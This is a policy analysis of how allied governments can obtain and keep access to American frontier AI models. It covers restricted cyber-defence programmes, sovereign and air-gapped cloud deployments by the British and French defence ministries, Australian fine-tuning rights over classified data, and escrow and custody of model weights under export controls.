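A restricted version gives the recipient capabilities that the public lacks, mostly in a few fields. It would help a state defend its networks and perhaps speed up its medical research, but it would do little more than the public version for tax collection, schools or most of industry. None of the programmes allows unrestricted use. Glasswing's partners may use Mythos only for defence, so an allied cyber force could not use it for offensive operations.

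The advantage may also be short-lived. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Raconteur reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos. The gap is too small to show that either model was better. But OpenAI had agreed to provide GPT-5.5 to the EU, so the similar scores suggest that the EU lost less by waiting for Mythos than the political argument implied. Losing access to one company's programme matters less as more suppliers reach this level.

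Monitoring is the less visible drawback. Anthropic keeps queries to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. It promises not to train on this data and to log every time staff view it. It has also told the US government that it will report significant patterns of misuse. These precautions are sensible for a model that can break into networks, but they give an American company a month's record of the weaknesses an allied agency has been investigating. The company, rather than the ally, also judges which of the agency's requests look like misuse.

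An ally could reduce some of these problems by negotiating better terms. It could ask for the right to nominate its own agencies, up to an agreed number, instead of leaving each admission to the developer's estimate of global harm. It could also agree the permitted uses in advance with both the developer and the US government. Finally, it could ask for a deadline for access to new models, as a buyer of guaranteed capacity would. With such a deadline, ENISA would have received Mythos 5.1 in September.

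## Models run on a state's own premises: British and French defence deployments

When an ally uses Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps a month's record of its queries, and the US government can order the company to end the service. Running the model on machines in the ally's own building reduces both problems. Suppliers sell this arrangement as "sovereign" AI, but they also use the term for two other products over which they keep much more control.

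### Three products called sovereign

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a study for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sorts the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three types.

The simplest arrangement is a data centre in the customer's country that the foreign provider still owns and runs. Google Cloud planned to offer British users Gemini 3.5 Flash this way by late June 2026, with documents kept and processed in Britain. Some providers let customers hold their own encryption keys, so the provider cannot read stored files. Questions sent to a model are harder to protect because the chips ordinarily have to process them unencrypted.

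American law also reaches these data centres. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) explains that under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can make a provider hand over records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. Customer-held encryption keys limit what the provider can produce but don't remove this legal power. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will fight any order to suspend service, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that such an order could come.

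In the next type of deployment, a local company runs a cloud built on a foreign provider's technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, runs a version of Google's cloud that has France's highest security certification. Its staff can monitor Google's updates and, in exceptional circumstances, block or reverse them. If the connection to Google were cut, S3NS could keep operating for up to 12 months, according to Google executives Gupta and Haridas in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*. By comparison, the Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Anthropic.

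The third type is an air-gapped installation on the customer's own site. Google's version needs no connection to Google or the internet, and its customers include NATO's communications agency, the German armed forces and the British Ministry of Defence.

| | Provider's data centre in the country | Cloud run by a local operator | Air-gapped installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | Provider, within the limits of encryption and contract | Local operator | Administrators on the site |
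| Who can stop the service | Provider, or the US government through it | Local operator at once; provider over months, by ending updates | Whoever runs the site; supplier slowly, unless it also controls a key |
| Who installs updates | Provider | Provider supplies them; operator can block some | Operator on the site, from packages the provider supplies |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two types. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, but only staff who live in the EU operate it. Meinhardt and colleagues think this arrangement protects less against American law than a cloud owned by a local partner.

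### What the Ministry of Defence bought

The British government announced its £400 million contract with Google Cloud (about $540 million at the time) on 12 September 2025, days before President Trump's state visit. That is slightly more than the estimated cost of training Grok 4, but the ministry's money pays for a whole secure cloud, including storage, networks and ordinary computing, over a period that neither side has published.

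Defence intelligence and national security specialists will use the system to share secret information with partners, above all the United States, according to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*. The government promised that critical data would stay "under direct UK control". This sharing gives Britain some protection against a cut-off, because American agencies would lose part of their own link to British intelligence. It also means Britain chose the system partly for compatibility with the ally it would depend on.

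Google Cloud (2025) identified the platform as Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped and said it would hire a dedicated team in Britain to manage it. This complicates the promise of direct control, because an air gap prevents remote logins but doesn't restrict administrators on site. British secrecy law and security clearance would bind these employees, though their employer would still answer to an American parent company. Google lets customers choose another company to operate the system, and a ministry worried about revocation would have good reason to do so or to train its own staff.

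It isn't publicly known whether the ministry uses a Gemini model. Google said only that the platform would allow the "responsible integration" of its advanced AI tools, and the government referred to AI in equally general terms. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Gemini had become generally available on the air-gapped platform on 27 August. That was 16 days before the announcement, so the option existed.

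TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro would become the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises, including air-gapped ones. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models on the same terms. If the ministry took Gemini at the start, it may have received this version, but neither side has confirmed this.

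Australia followed in December 2025 with a multi-year agreement for Google's air-gapped cloud. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) listed "ongoing upgrades" among the benefits. Buyers of this kind of system pay for software upgrades as well as machines, and the supplier can stop the upgrades without touching the machines.

### The French agreement with Mistral

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris. The agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's other services and attached bodies such as the atomic energy commission use Mistral's models and software on French infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so the announcement did not show how many people would use the models or for what.

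The US government can't revoke access to a Mistral model by writing to an American developer, because Mistral is French. If Mistral refused to cooperate, the French government could act under French law. Many of Mistral's models also have openly available weights, so a copy would keep working even if the company failed.

The French arrangement still depends on foreign suppliers, because Mistral trains and runs its models on American-designed chips. A foreign company can also buy a domestic developer. Meinhardt and colleagues mention that the Canadian company Cohere has been acquiring Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national language model. France could probably block a sale of Mistral to a foreign buyer, but it would then have to make sure the company had enough money to keep up with its competitors.

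Mistral's best models have generally scored below Google's on public indexes that combine many tests. France would be giving up considerable capability for its independence if the British ministry could install Google's newest model, but an isolated site gets whichever model the supplier has packaged for it, which may be much older. Google Cloud's documentation for a related product, which runs on the customer's premises but stays connected to Google, lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) show that by 23 November 2026, one of Google's hosted tools for finding software flaws used Gemini 3.8 Flash by default and offered a preview of Gemini 4 Neon.

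The gap between the models that British and French officers use may therefore be smaller than the gap between the two companies. Google has been trying to narrow the delay. In April it announced a preview of its latest Flash models for connected customers on new Nvidia chips, and said it already supported air-gapped customers (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). But Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line, so even a quick update would not give the ministry Google's best model.

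Britain could also combine the two approaches. Google's platform runs open models as well as Gemini, so the ministry could install an open Mistral model beside Gemini and practise switching between them. This would protect the ministry if Google withdrew Gemini, but both models would still run on Google's platform.

### After a cut-off

If Washington ordered Google to stop supporting the British installation, the model would still answer questions the next morning. Gupta and Haridas write that Google "cannot remotely access or shut down" an air-gapped customer's work because there is no physical connection. Users of Fable 5 did not have this protection in June.

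Losing the staff would be a more immediate worry than losing the software. If Google's team ran the installation and the order forbade Google to help, the ministry might have to find new administrators within days. Few people outside Google would already have security clearance and know the system.

Expiry dates would cause the next problems. The parts of a cloud system identify themselves to one another with certificates, digital documents that are valid for a fixed period. When a part's certificate expires, other parts reject its connections, and a service can stop even though every machine is working. In an older version of a related Google Cloud product, certificates for individual components lasted one year and those for the authorities that issue them lasted five. Some software licences also expire, which can stop a service too.

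Administrators can renew many certificates themselves, but some renewals depend on the supplier. Google added a tool for renewing certain expiring certificates to the small, portable version of its air-gapped system in a July 2026 update, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.6 release notes* (2026). A customer cut off in June would not have had the tool. The portable version uses another certificate to check that updates are genuine, which administrators should replace periodically, according to Google Cloud's *Rotate package validation certificate*. Administrators of an isolated system could also set its clock back to before the expiry date, but this crude remedy would make the security logs hard to trust.

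Security patches would stop on the day of the order, and their absence would matter more each month. Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* gives each minor version a year of support from its publication. Customers must normally install a new version within 60 days, or 120 at the latest, and cannot skip one. A ministry that had just installed a version at the 120-day limit would have about eight months before Google considered that version too old to patch. Google also warns that it sometimes cannot fix a flaw in an older version.

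An air-gapped system can go longer without patches than a website can, because an attacker first has to get inside. But attackers can get in through infected memory sticks, dishonest staff or compromised deliveries. The officials who approved the system for secret material might also withdraw their approval if nobody could repair known flaws. In that case, the British government itself would switch off the model, months after Washington's order.

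Hardware would deteriorate over years. Google's air-gapped system runs on purpose-built machines that Google supplies, so a ministry can't simply order replacements from another manufacturer. It could repair one server with parts from another, but each repair would leave it able to serve fewer users. New AI chips might also be unavailable, because the United States controls their export. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of these controls. A ministry could slow this decline by buying several years of spare parts at the outset.

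The model would meanwhile fall behind newer ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop in June 2026, distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models. The ministry's cyber-defence teams would probably be the first to need a replacement, and they could not get one through the same contract.

Even without a political crisis, a local copy has an advantage over the hosted service because a ministry can keep using it after the hosted version is retired. In April, Google Cloud (2026) set 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for its hosted Gemini 2.5 models. Hosted customers who had tested their software against 2.5 Pro would have to move to another model. A ministry with its own copy could test the replacement thoroughly before switching.

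### Weights that need the supplier's key

Suppliers worry that someone at the customer's site will copy the weights. Encryption can prevent this, but it may also restore the supplier's power to stop the model.

The supplier encrypts the weights before sending them. At the customer's site, the processor creates a sealed region of memory that even the machine's administrators cannot read. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in that region and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The supplier checks the signature and the fingerprint, a step called remote attestation. If both are correct, the supplier releases the decryption key into the sealed region, where the chips decrypt the weights and run the model, so the customer gets the model's answers without getting a readable copy of the weights.

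Whoever controls the key can refuse to release it. The sealed memory loses its contents when the machine shuts down, so in the simplest design the customer needs the supplier's approval at every restart. The supplier can also require approval more often.

Google's connected product for customers' own premises runs on a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which the customer buys and a Google technician visits to install the software. The server must stay in constant contact with Google so that Google can keep checking the sealed machines in which the model runs. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes, those machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud's documentation. An order from the US government could therefore stop a model on a ministry's premises within the hour, as could a severed internet cable. The check also relies on a service from Intel, another American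 company.

The Ministry of Defence did not buy this product, and a 30-minute check could not work across an air gap. But the supplier could apply a slower version of the same control to an isolated system by issuing a key that expires after six months and delivering its replacement on a disk. Users could not tell this installation from one with a permanent key unless the replacement failed to arrive.

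A recipient should therefore ask where the key is, how long it lasts and whether the model can restart without the supplier. As a compromise, the supplier could release the key once, into a tamper-resistant device that stays on the recipient's site. The device would have to be able to approve replacement servers, because otherwise the recipient would need the supplier again after the first serious hardware failure. The supplier would keep much of its protection against theft, but it may well refuse because it could no longer shut the model off, even if the model turned out to be dangerous. Readable weights would solve the recipient's problem more completely, but they are easier to steal.

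### Has the dependence gone or moved?

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI and concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. A country that keeps its data at home may still need the supplier's chips, software and permission. Changing supplier is expensive, and the most capable alternative is usually American too. OpenAI's programme for governments adapts its models to local needs but does not let governments inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI also shelved its Stargate UK computing project on its own initiative, so a sovereign project can end for commercial reasons without any intervention by the US government.

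Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Landay, who co-wrote the study, consults for Google. The main finding is awkward for those companies, so it is unlikely to be a product of their funding. The advice that governments should avoid losing access to frontier technology suits the companies better.

The finding is also less certain for air-gapped systems, which Meinhardt and colleagues did not map systematically because governments disclose so little about them. They question whether some are as isolated as the name implies, and warn that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" through their close ties to American cloud companies. For Google's air-gapped product, the more likely danger is slow decline after support ends.

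Google disputes that its customers depend on its goodwill. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's claim that it cannot shut down the air-gapped version remotely. Gupta and Haridas make three promises that cover Google's cloud as a whole. If a government orders Google to suspend its service, the company will use every available legal means to resist or limit the order. If Google can no longer operate a cloud that someone else could run, it will arrange for a qualified company to take over. It will also let qualified local companies use its code to provide its services in their own countries.

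This is a good answer to the fear of a sudden shutdown. Legal resistance is less reassuring after Anthropic complied quickly in June. The promise about code could be very valuable if a British company already had the code, and the staff to maintain it, before a dispute began, because an American order might forbid the transfer afterwards. The promise does not mention Gemini's weights, so a British operator could be able to repair the cloud but not replace the model.

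The US government could settle some of these doubts, but its offer of "sovereign AI" to partners is limited. Chavez, who previously worked on public policy at Google and Microsoft, notes that the White House has offered partners control over how they use American systems. As of February, it had not guaranteed uninterrupted access or the right to keep operating them if American policy changed.

A recipient can test these claims before accepting an installation. The ministry could run a copy for three months with no deliveries and no help from Google's staff, and set the clock forward past the main expiry dates. Its own engineers would restart the servers, replace a failed one and restore the model from a backup. The contract should then cover anything they could not do without calling Google.

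## Fine-tuning rights: Australia's question of who controls a model trained on its secrets

A model running in a defence ministry's own building has no information from the ministry's secret files until staff supply them. They can attach the relevant files to each question or train the model on the whole collection. Training may make the model better at the ministry's work, but it also makes it hard to say who controls the resulting model. *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, raised this problem just after Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia.

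### A secret file and a better model

Australia marks some documents AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only), which restricts them to Australian personnel. The article describes a hypothetical in which Australia uses years of AUSTEO intelligence to improve its own defence model. The files are still easy to classify and lock away, but the model may now be better than earlier systems at identifying an adversary's submarine or interpreting satellite images, which raises the question of whether that skill is AUSTEO too. The article argues that although a marking can stay with a secret, it cannot settle who controls the abilities a model gained by learning it.

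If Australia applied release markings to weights as well as documents, the whole tuned model would become AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only). American engineers could no longer administer it or examine it for faults, so Australia would have to run it on its own machines with cleared staff, rather than on an ordinary service run by an American company. The marking would restrict access to the model, but it would not oblige Anthropic to keep licensing the underlying model or to replace it with newer ones.

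The article describes an Australian system that might combine an American base model, Australian classified data, a fine-tuned version of that model hosted in Australia, local servers, and updates from Anthropic. Australia would own the data and perhaps the servers, but most of the system's ability would still come from the base model, which is mainly subject to American law.

The article compares this with the F-35 fighter, which needs continual reprogramming to be fully useful. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the aircraft's mission data. Keeping access to a current model is harder because developers replace models so quickly. Australia could negotiate perfect access to one model, only for a successor to overtake it within six months. An F-35 with old mission data can also still take off, whereas a hosted model becomes unavailable when the provider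 retires it.

The US government has already obtained tuning rights of this kind. According to the Lowy Institute, Anthropic's agreement with the US defence department provided for prototypes tuned on defence data. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic finished any before the two sides fell out in February 2026. If it did, the department could give the same data to OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to repeat the training.

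### Training on examples and training by reward

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example questions paired with the answers it wants. An analyst might, for instance, write the correct report for each of several hundred satellite images. The training software compares the model's predictions with the analyst's report and adjusts the weights to make that report more probable. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

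Reinforcement fine-tuning, or training by reward, needs a way to score answers instead of a model answer to copy. The software samples several answers to each question and a grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model, gives each a number. The software then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats the process. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a model that checks a company's security policy. Half the score is for the right verdict and half for the explanation, so an answer with the right verdict and an explanation worth 0.5 scores:

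0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Two conditions limit this method's use in intelligence work. Experts working separately should agree on the right answer, and the model must already succeed some of the time. If it never identifies the submarine, every answer scores zero and the training has nothing to reinforce. A ministry could first train the model on examples until it sometimes succeeds, then switch to rewards, which Google's service allows.

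Google's reward training also accepts images and audio, so the Australian example is technically plausible, but Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists only two locations for this training, one in the United States and one in the EU. An Australian or British ministry would have to send its data abroad, which rules out the public cloud service for AUSTEO files.

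### The adapter and the model it belongs to

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. LoRA is cheaper and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can achieve higher quality, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

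Suppose one layer of the model contains a square grid of weights, W, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. That is 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights. The adapter replaces a full grid of corrections with two thin grids, B and A. B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplied together, they produce a correction for every weight in the layer:

W′ = W + BA.

The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but requires more numbers. At rank 16, the adapter for this layer has 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original layer.

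Five hundred such layers would contain about 33.6 billion weights and take up 67 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The adapter would take up about 262 megabytes. An official could carry the adapter out of the building on a memory stick, and a contract could easily make it the ministry's property.

But the adapter contains only corrections to one set of weights. BA can't generate answers without W. If a developer changes W, even in a new version with layers of the same size, the old corrections no longer match the weights and the ministry has to train again. Australia could therefore own its adapter and still depend on the American developer for the model that makes it useful. The developer would need the adapter to offer the Australian version to anyone else, but it has plenty of other customers.

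The adapter also needs protection, because someone who stole it and had access to the base model might recover some of the information in the secret files used to train the adapter.

### What developers allowed in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, reports that OpenAI will add no newer models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had scheduled o4-mini, the only model it offered for training by reward, to shut down on 23 October 2026 along with its tuned versions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their tuned versions follow on 14 January 2027. A customer that finished tuning GPT-4.1 on 6 January could use the result for just over a week.

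OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October, giving three months' notice, apparently half the minimum its policy sets for generally available models. Under the policy, some customers may also be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown. A government could try to secure such an arrangement in advance.

Microsoft keeps tuned copies of the same models running for longer. Under its schedule from June, the ordinary GPT-4.1 retires on 14 October 2026, but tuned versions run for another year. That is nine months longer than on OpenAI's own service. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says hundreds of customers had used tuned versions of those two models. A provider can evidently keep an old base model running when enough customers want it, so retirement dates are negotiable.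 Microsoft (2026) also offers reward training of GPT-5, a newer model, to approved customers.

Google allowed reward training of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from its smaller, cheaper lines, according to its August documentation. Tessl reports that Claude can be tuned through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, but it is unclear whether this includes any current model.

| Service | Models customers can tune | Where the tuned model runs | After the base model retires |
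|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Older models, for existing customers until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI's service | Tuned version stops the same day |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | Older OpenAI models; GPT-5 for approved customers | Customer's account on Microsoft's cloud | Tuned GPT-4.1 runs for another year |
| Google Cloud, August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, by reward | Customer's account on Google's cloud, in the US or EU | Google ends access to the base model |

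None of these public offers includes the newest flagship models. A state that wanted to tune them would need special terms, as the US defence department had with Anthropic.

A fine-tuned model in a customer's own account is still on the provider's machines. Microsoft lets customers copy a tuned model between regions, but only within the same organisation's account on its cloud. Google lets customers encrypt a tuned model with keys they manage themselves, but the keys protect only the stored files. OpenAI requires customers to upload their training files, which it screens automatically. It also charges customers less to use the tuned model if they share their data with it, but a defence ministry should not accept that discount.

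Running a tuned Gemini model costs 1.5 times as much as running the ordinary one. Retirement of the base model adds a recurring cost. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer named Cristobal reported that a tuned model was due to expire on the same day as its base and asked whether replacing it would mean paying for all the tuning again. The reply was that the model was supported for now, but that policies could change. A ministry would probably spend less on the new tuning than on the work that followed, because its analysts would have to repeat their tests and its security officials might have to approve the new version.

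### How much better is a tuned model?

Published evidence from defence ministries is scarce, partly because a good score on a secret task can also be secret. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov, for example, gave no test scores. Early testers of OpenAI's reward training reported a 40% performance improvement over untuned models, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. That figure is poor evidence for what a navy would gain, because it could describe a rise from 50% to 70% or from 10% to 14%, and because companies that volunteer for an early trial probably have tasks that suit the method.

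The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. This makes the right to train a model further look more valuable. But developers do most of this work themselves, with far more computing power and data than a ministry would use to make an adapter, and their next general model may outperform one the ministry tuned a year earlier.

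A ministry can measure the gain from tuning for itself by keeping some questions out of the training data. If the untuned model answered 60% of 200 such questions correctly and the tuned model answered 70%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 percentage points, treating the two scores as independent. The ten-point gain would be barely distinguishable from luck. The ministry should also test the untuned model with the relevant files attached to each question, and the newest general model it can get. If either does as well as the tuned model, the ministry can avoid the cost of tuning and the problem of marking the weights.

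### The developer's objection

Developers have a safety reason to restrict tuning, which can undo some of a model's refusal training even when the customer does not intend it. VentureBeat warned customers of OpenAI's reward training that research had found tuned models more likely to invent answers and more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round their safeguards. Developers therefore screen training data and may test a tuned model before letting a customer use it.

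Automatic screening is a minor inconvenience when the training data is ordinary business data, but with AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) files the developer would have to approve training on material its staff may not see. Australia could run the developer's screening software on its own isolated machines and have cleared Australian testers check the tuned model, telling the developer only whether it passed. The developer would have to trust those testers. Britain would be well placed to offer such an arrangement, because American developers already rely on its AISI to test their safeguards.

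The supplier can also keep its filters outside the model, where tuning does not change them. This works best on a hosted service, but the most secret data should not be put on one. If the tuned model ran in Australia's own building, Australian administrators might be able to switch the filters off, so a developer would have reason to refuse that arrangement or to insist on sealed weights.

### What survives a cut-off

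Fine-tuning rights give a state a model that fits its own work, and its staff learn how to prepare data, design graders and measure results. These rights do not make the supply more secure. They may make a cut-off more damaging, because the state loses the tuned version and the work that went into it as well as the general model.

If the tuned model was on a hosted service, Australia would lose it at once. An adapter saved at home would be useless unless Australia also had a working copy of the exact base model. Australia would still have the examples, graders and test questions if it had kept its own copies, and its staff could use them to tune an open-weight model. They would have to train a new adapter and do without any general ability the open model lacked.

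Ready-made fine-tuning services already exist. In March 2026, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced managed training for a dozen open-weight models on AWS. Ten came from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, though DeepSeek had built some of its models on Meta's Llama. A defence ministry might reject those ten on security grounds. The largest of the others, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is American, but Australia could download it in advance and keep it. Amazon is also American, so Australia would need the hardware and skill to train the model without it.

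The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney has proposed that Australia negotiate memoranda with leading American laboratories on access to frontier models, and make American data-centre construction in Australia conditional on commitments to provide inference access. Inference access would let Australia use finished models but would not by itself include a right to fine-tune them. An agreement would have to grant that right separately, state which models it covers and require the laboratory to keep each tuned version running until Australia had trained and tested its replacement. Australia could also tune an open-weight model on the same data each year to learn, before any dispute, how much performance it would lose by switching.

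## Custody of weights: export rules, security and the allied partnership proposal

Australia could keep using its tuned model after a cut-off only if it also held the base weights, which custody would give it. Of the six forms of access, custody is the closest substitute for having a model of one's own, and the one American developers have the most reason to refuse. No government has announced that it holds a readable copy of another country's closed frontier model, so the evidence on custody comes mostly from proposals, export rules and security assessments.

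### Readable, encrypted and sealed copies

The holder of a readable copy can load the weights onto any suitable machine, inspect them, train them further and make more copies. The copy doesn't include the developer's filters, and the refusals trained into the weights offer little protection because the holder can fine-tune them away. Nevo, a security researcher at the American think tank RAND, makes this point about thieves in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, but it also applies to lawful holders.

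An encrypted copy may give its holder much less than a readable one, even in the same building. As with Google's connected product, the holder gets answers but no readable weights, and the supplier can stop the model by withholding the key. The holder can train the model further only in ways the supplier's software allows.

A sealed copy with a release trigger insures the recipient against losing the hosted service. The recipient stores encrypted weights but normally leaves them unused. If an agreed event occurs, such as a suspension of more than 30 days or the developer's bankruptcy, the keyholders release the key so the recipient can decrypt the weights. Companies already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for the source code of software they depend on.

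The value of the insurance depends on who holds the key. One method splits the key so that any two of three holders can rebuild it. If the key is the number 7, the supplier can draw the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give each holder a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. If the US government, Britain and a neutral body each held a point, Britain and the neutral body could open the copy without American consent.

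Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses a related technique called multiparty control, in which chips begin a training run only after every party has approved it. Giving every party a veto makes sense when the aim is to prevent a training run, but it would defeat the purpose of a sealed copy, since the supplier could refuse approval.

US export rules create another problem. Sending properly encrypted technology abroad can be done without it counting as an export, but handing over the key generally needs the same permission as exporting the technology itself. An American keyholder might therefore need a licence just when the US government had decided to cut Britain off. Britain would do better to insist on a licence when the developer deposits the copy, and to have it cover the later release of the key. The Commerce Department could still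 revoke that licence, but would have to do so openly.

Britain would also want proof that the sealed file contained the right model. The developer could decrypt the file in sealed memory on a test machine, and AISI could compare the model's answers with those of the hosted service. The developer would have to repeat the deposit and the test for each new model.

| | Readable copy | Encrypted copy with the supplier's key | Sealed copy with a release trigger |
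|---|---|---|---|
| Use in normal times | Unrestricted | Yes, while the supplier provides the key | None; the recipient uses the hosted service |
| Further training | Any kind | Only what the supplier's software allows | None before release; any kind afterwards |
| Copying | Easy | Only in encrypted form | Only in encrypted form before release |
| After a cut-off | Keeps working | Stops when the machine next needs the key | Becomes readable if the keyholders cooperate |

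### A copy fits on one server, but a government does not

Weights take up little space compared with the machines that produce them. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte:

1.05 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes.

An ordinary two-terabyte portable drive would hold the model's 1,050 gigabytes of weights. To run the model, the chips need the weights in their own fast memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 78 gigabytes for the temporary data the model keeps on every document and conversation in progress. That could be enough for a small team of analysts, but a few dozen people working with long documents might fill it.

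Serving a whole government takes far more hardware. A civil service of half a million people would need about a billion tokens a minute, or 16.7 million a second. If one server processed 10,000 tokens a second, reading and writing together, the government would need:

16.7 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1,670 servers, or more than 13,000 chips.

That is over twice as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The true speed could be several times higher or lower than assumed, depending on the model's design and how much text the system can reuse. At the assumed speed, NATO's average use in its busiest month would need only 12 servers.

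A state could afford custody of model weights for its intelligence analysts or cyber defenders long before it could for the whole civil service. It would also have to buy the chips in advance. If Britain received a sealed copy of the weights on the day of a cut-off but had only 20 spare servers, most departments would still have no model.

### The allied partnership proposal

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a partnership in which the US government, its allies and the leading companies build a shared computing cluster and train frontier models on it. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU members. The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. Belfield wrote the paper in September 2024 and released it as a preprint in July 2025.

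If the first model succeeded, the partnership would build a larger cluster for each new generation of models. Chipmakers could eventually sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it, so that most of the largest training runs took place on its clusters. Belfield stresses that this would not ban private training. For an ally, though, the effect would be close to a promise not to train alone, because the ally could not buy the chips.

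Belfield gives two ways for members to use the finished model. In option 1, users in every member state reach it through a central API. In option 2, the partnership sends the weights to a licensed body in each state, which could be a company or a public agency. That body may fine-tune the model for particular uses and offer access to others in its country.

His reason for option 1 is that a central service lowers the risk of theft and misuse. For option 2, he says states and companies may want the weights themselves, and running the model in several places could be more efficient and reduce delay. Delay matters little for most work. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 12,000 kilometres between London and Virginia takes at least 0.06 seconds, while a model often takes several seconds to answer. However, an AI agent that made 500 short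 requests one after another would lose half a minute.

Under option 2, the licensed body would still have the model if the United States ended the arrangement. For a recipient state, this is a better reason to prefer option 2 than those Belfield lists. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions, with allies notified or consulted. Unhappy allies could object or leave. Under option 1, a state that left would not keep the model, so threatening to leave would give it little influence unless the partnership badly needed its money, energy or chip-making equipment.

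Belfield mentions precedents for both lasting access and exclusion. British submarines carry American Trident missiles and carried American Polaris missiles before that, so deep dependence on a US weapon can last for decades. But Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States excluded them from the bomb programme after the war. A British negotiator could reasonably conclude from the second case that Britain needs written terms of access before it contributes anything.

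### Could a licensed body build a frontier model?

The partnership is supposed to concentrate frontier training in one well-guarded place, but Option 2 would send the resulting weights to perhaps a dozen others. Belfield recognises the danger and says inspectors would have to stop licensed bodies from copying the weights or fine-tuning the model in ways that give it dangerous abilities. He compares the arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, with the International Atomic Energy Agency monitoring.

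The comparison with nuclear fuel makes the inspectors' job look easier than it would be. An inspector can discover that uranium has been diverted by weighing the stock, but copying the weights leaves the original file unchanged. Reactor fuel also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas readable weights already contain the results of the most expensive stage of development.

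A licensed body that served even a few departments would have enough servers to retrain the weights. A common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores recent changes as well as the weights. For the 1.05-trillion-parameter model, that is 16.8 terabytes, or 15 of the eight-chip servers, plus some room for the training data.

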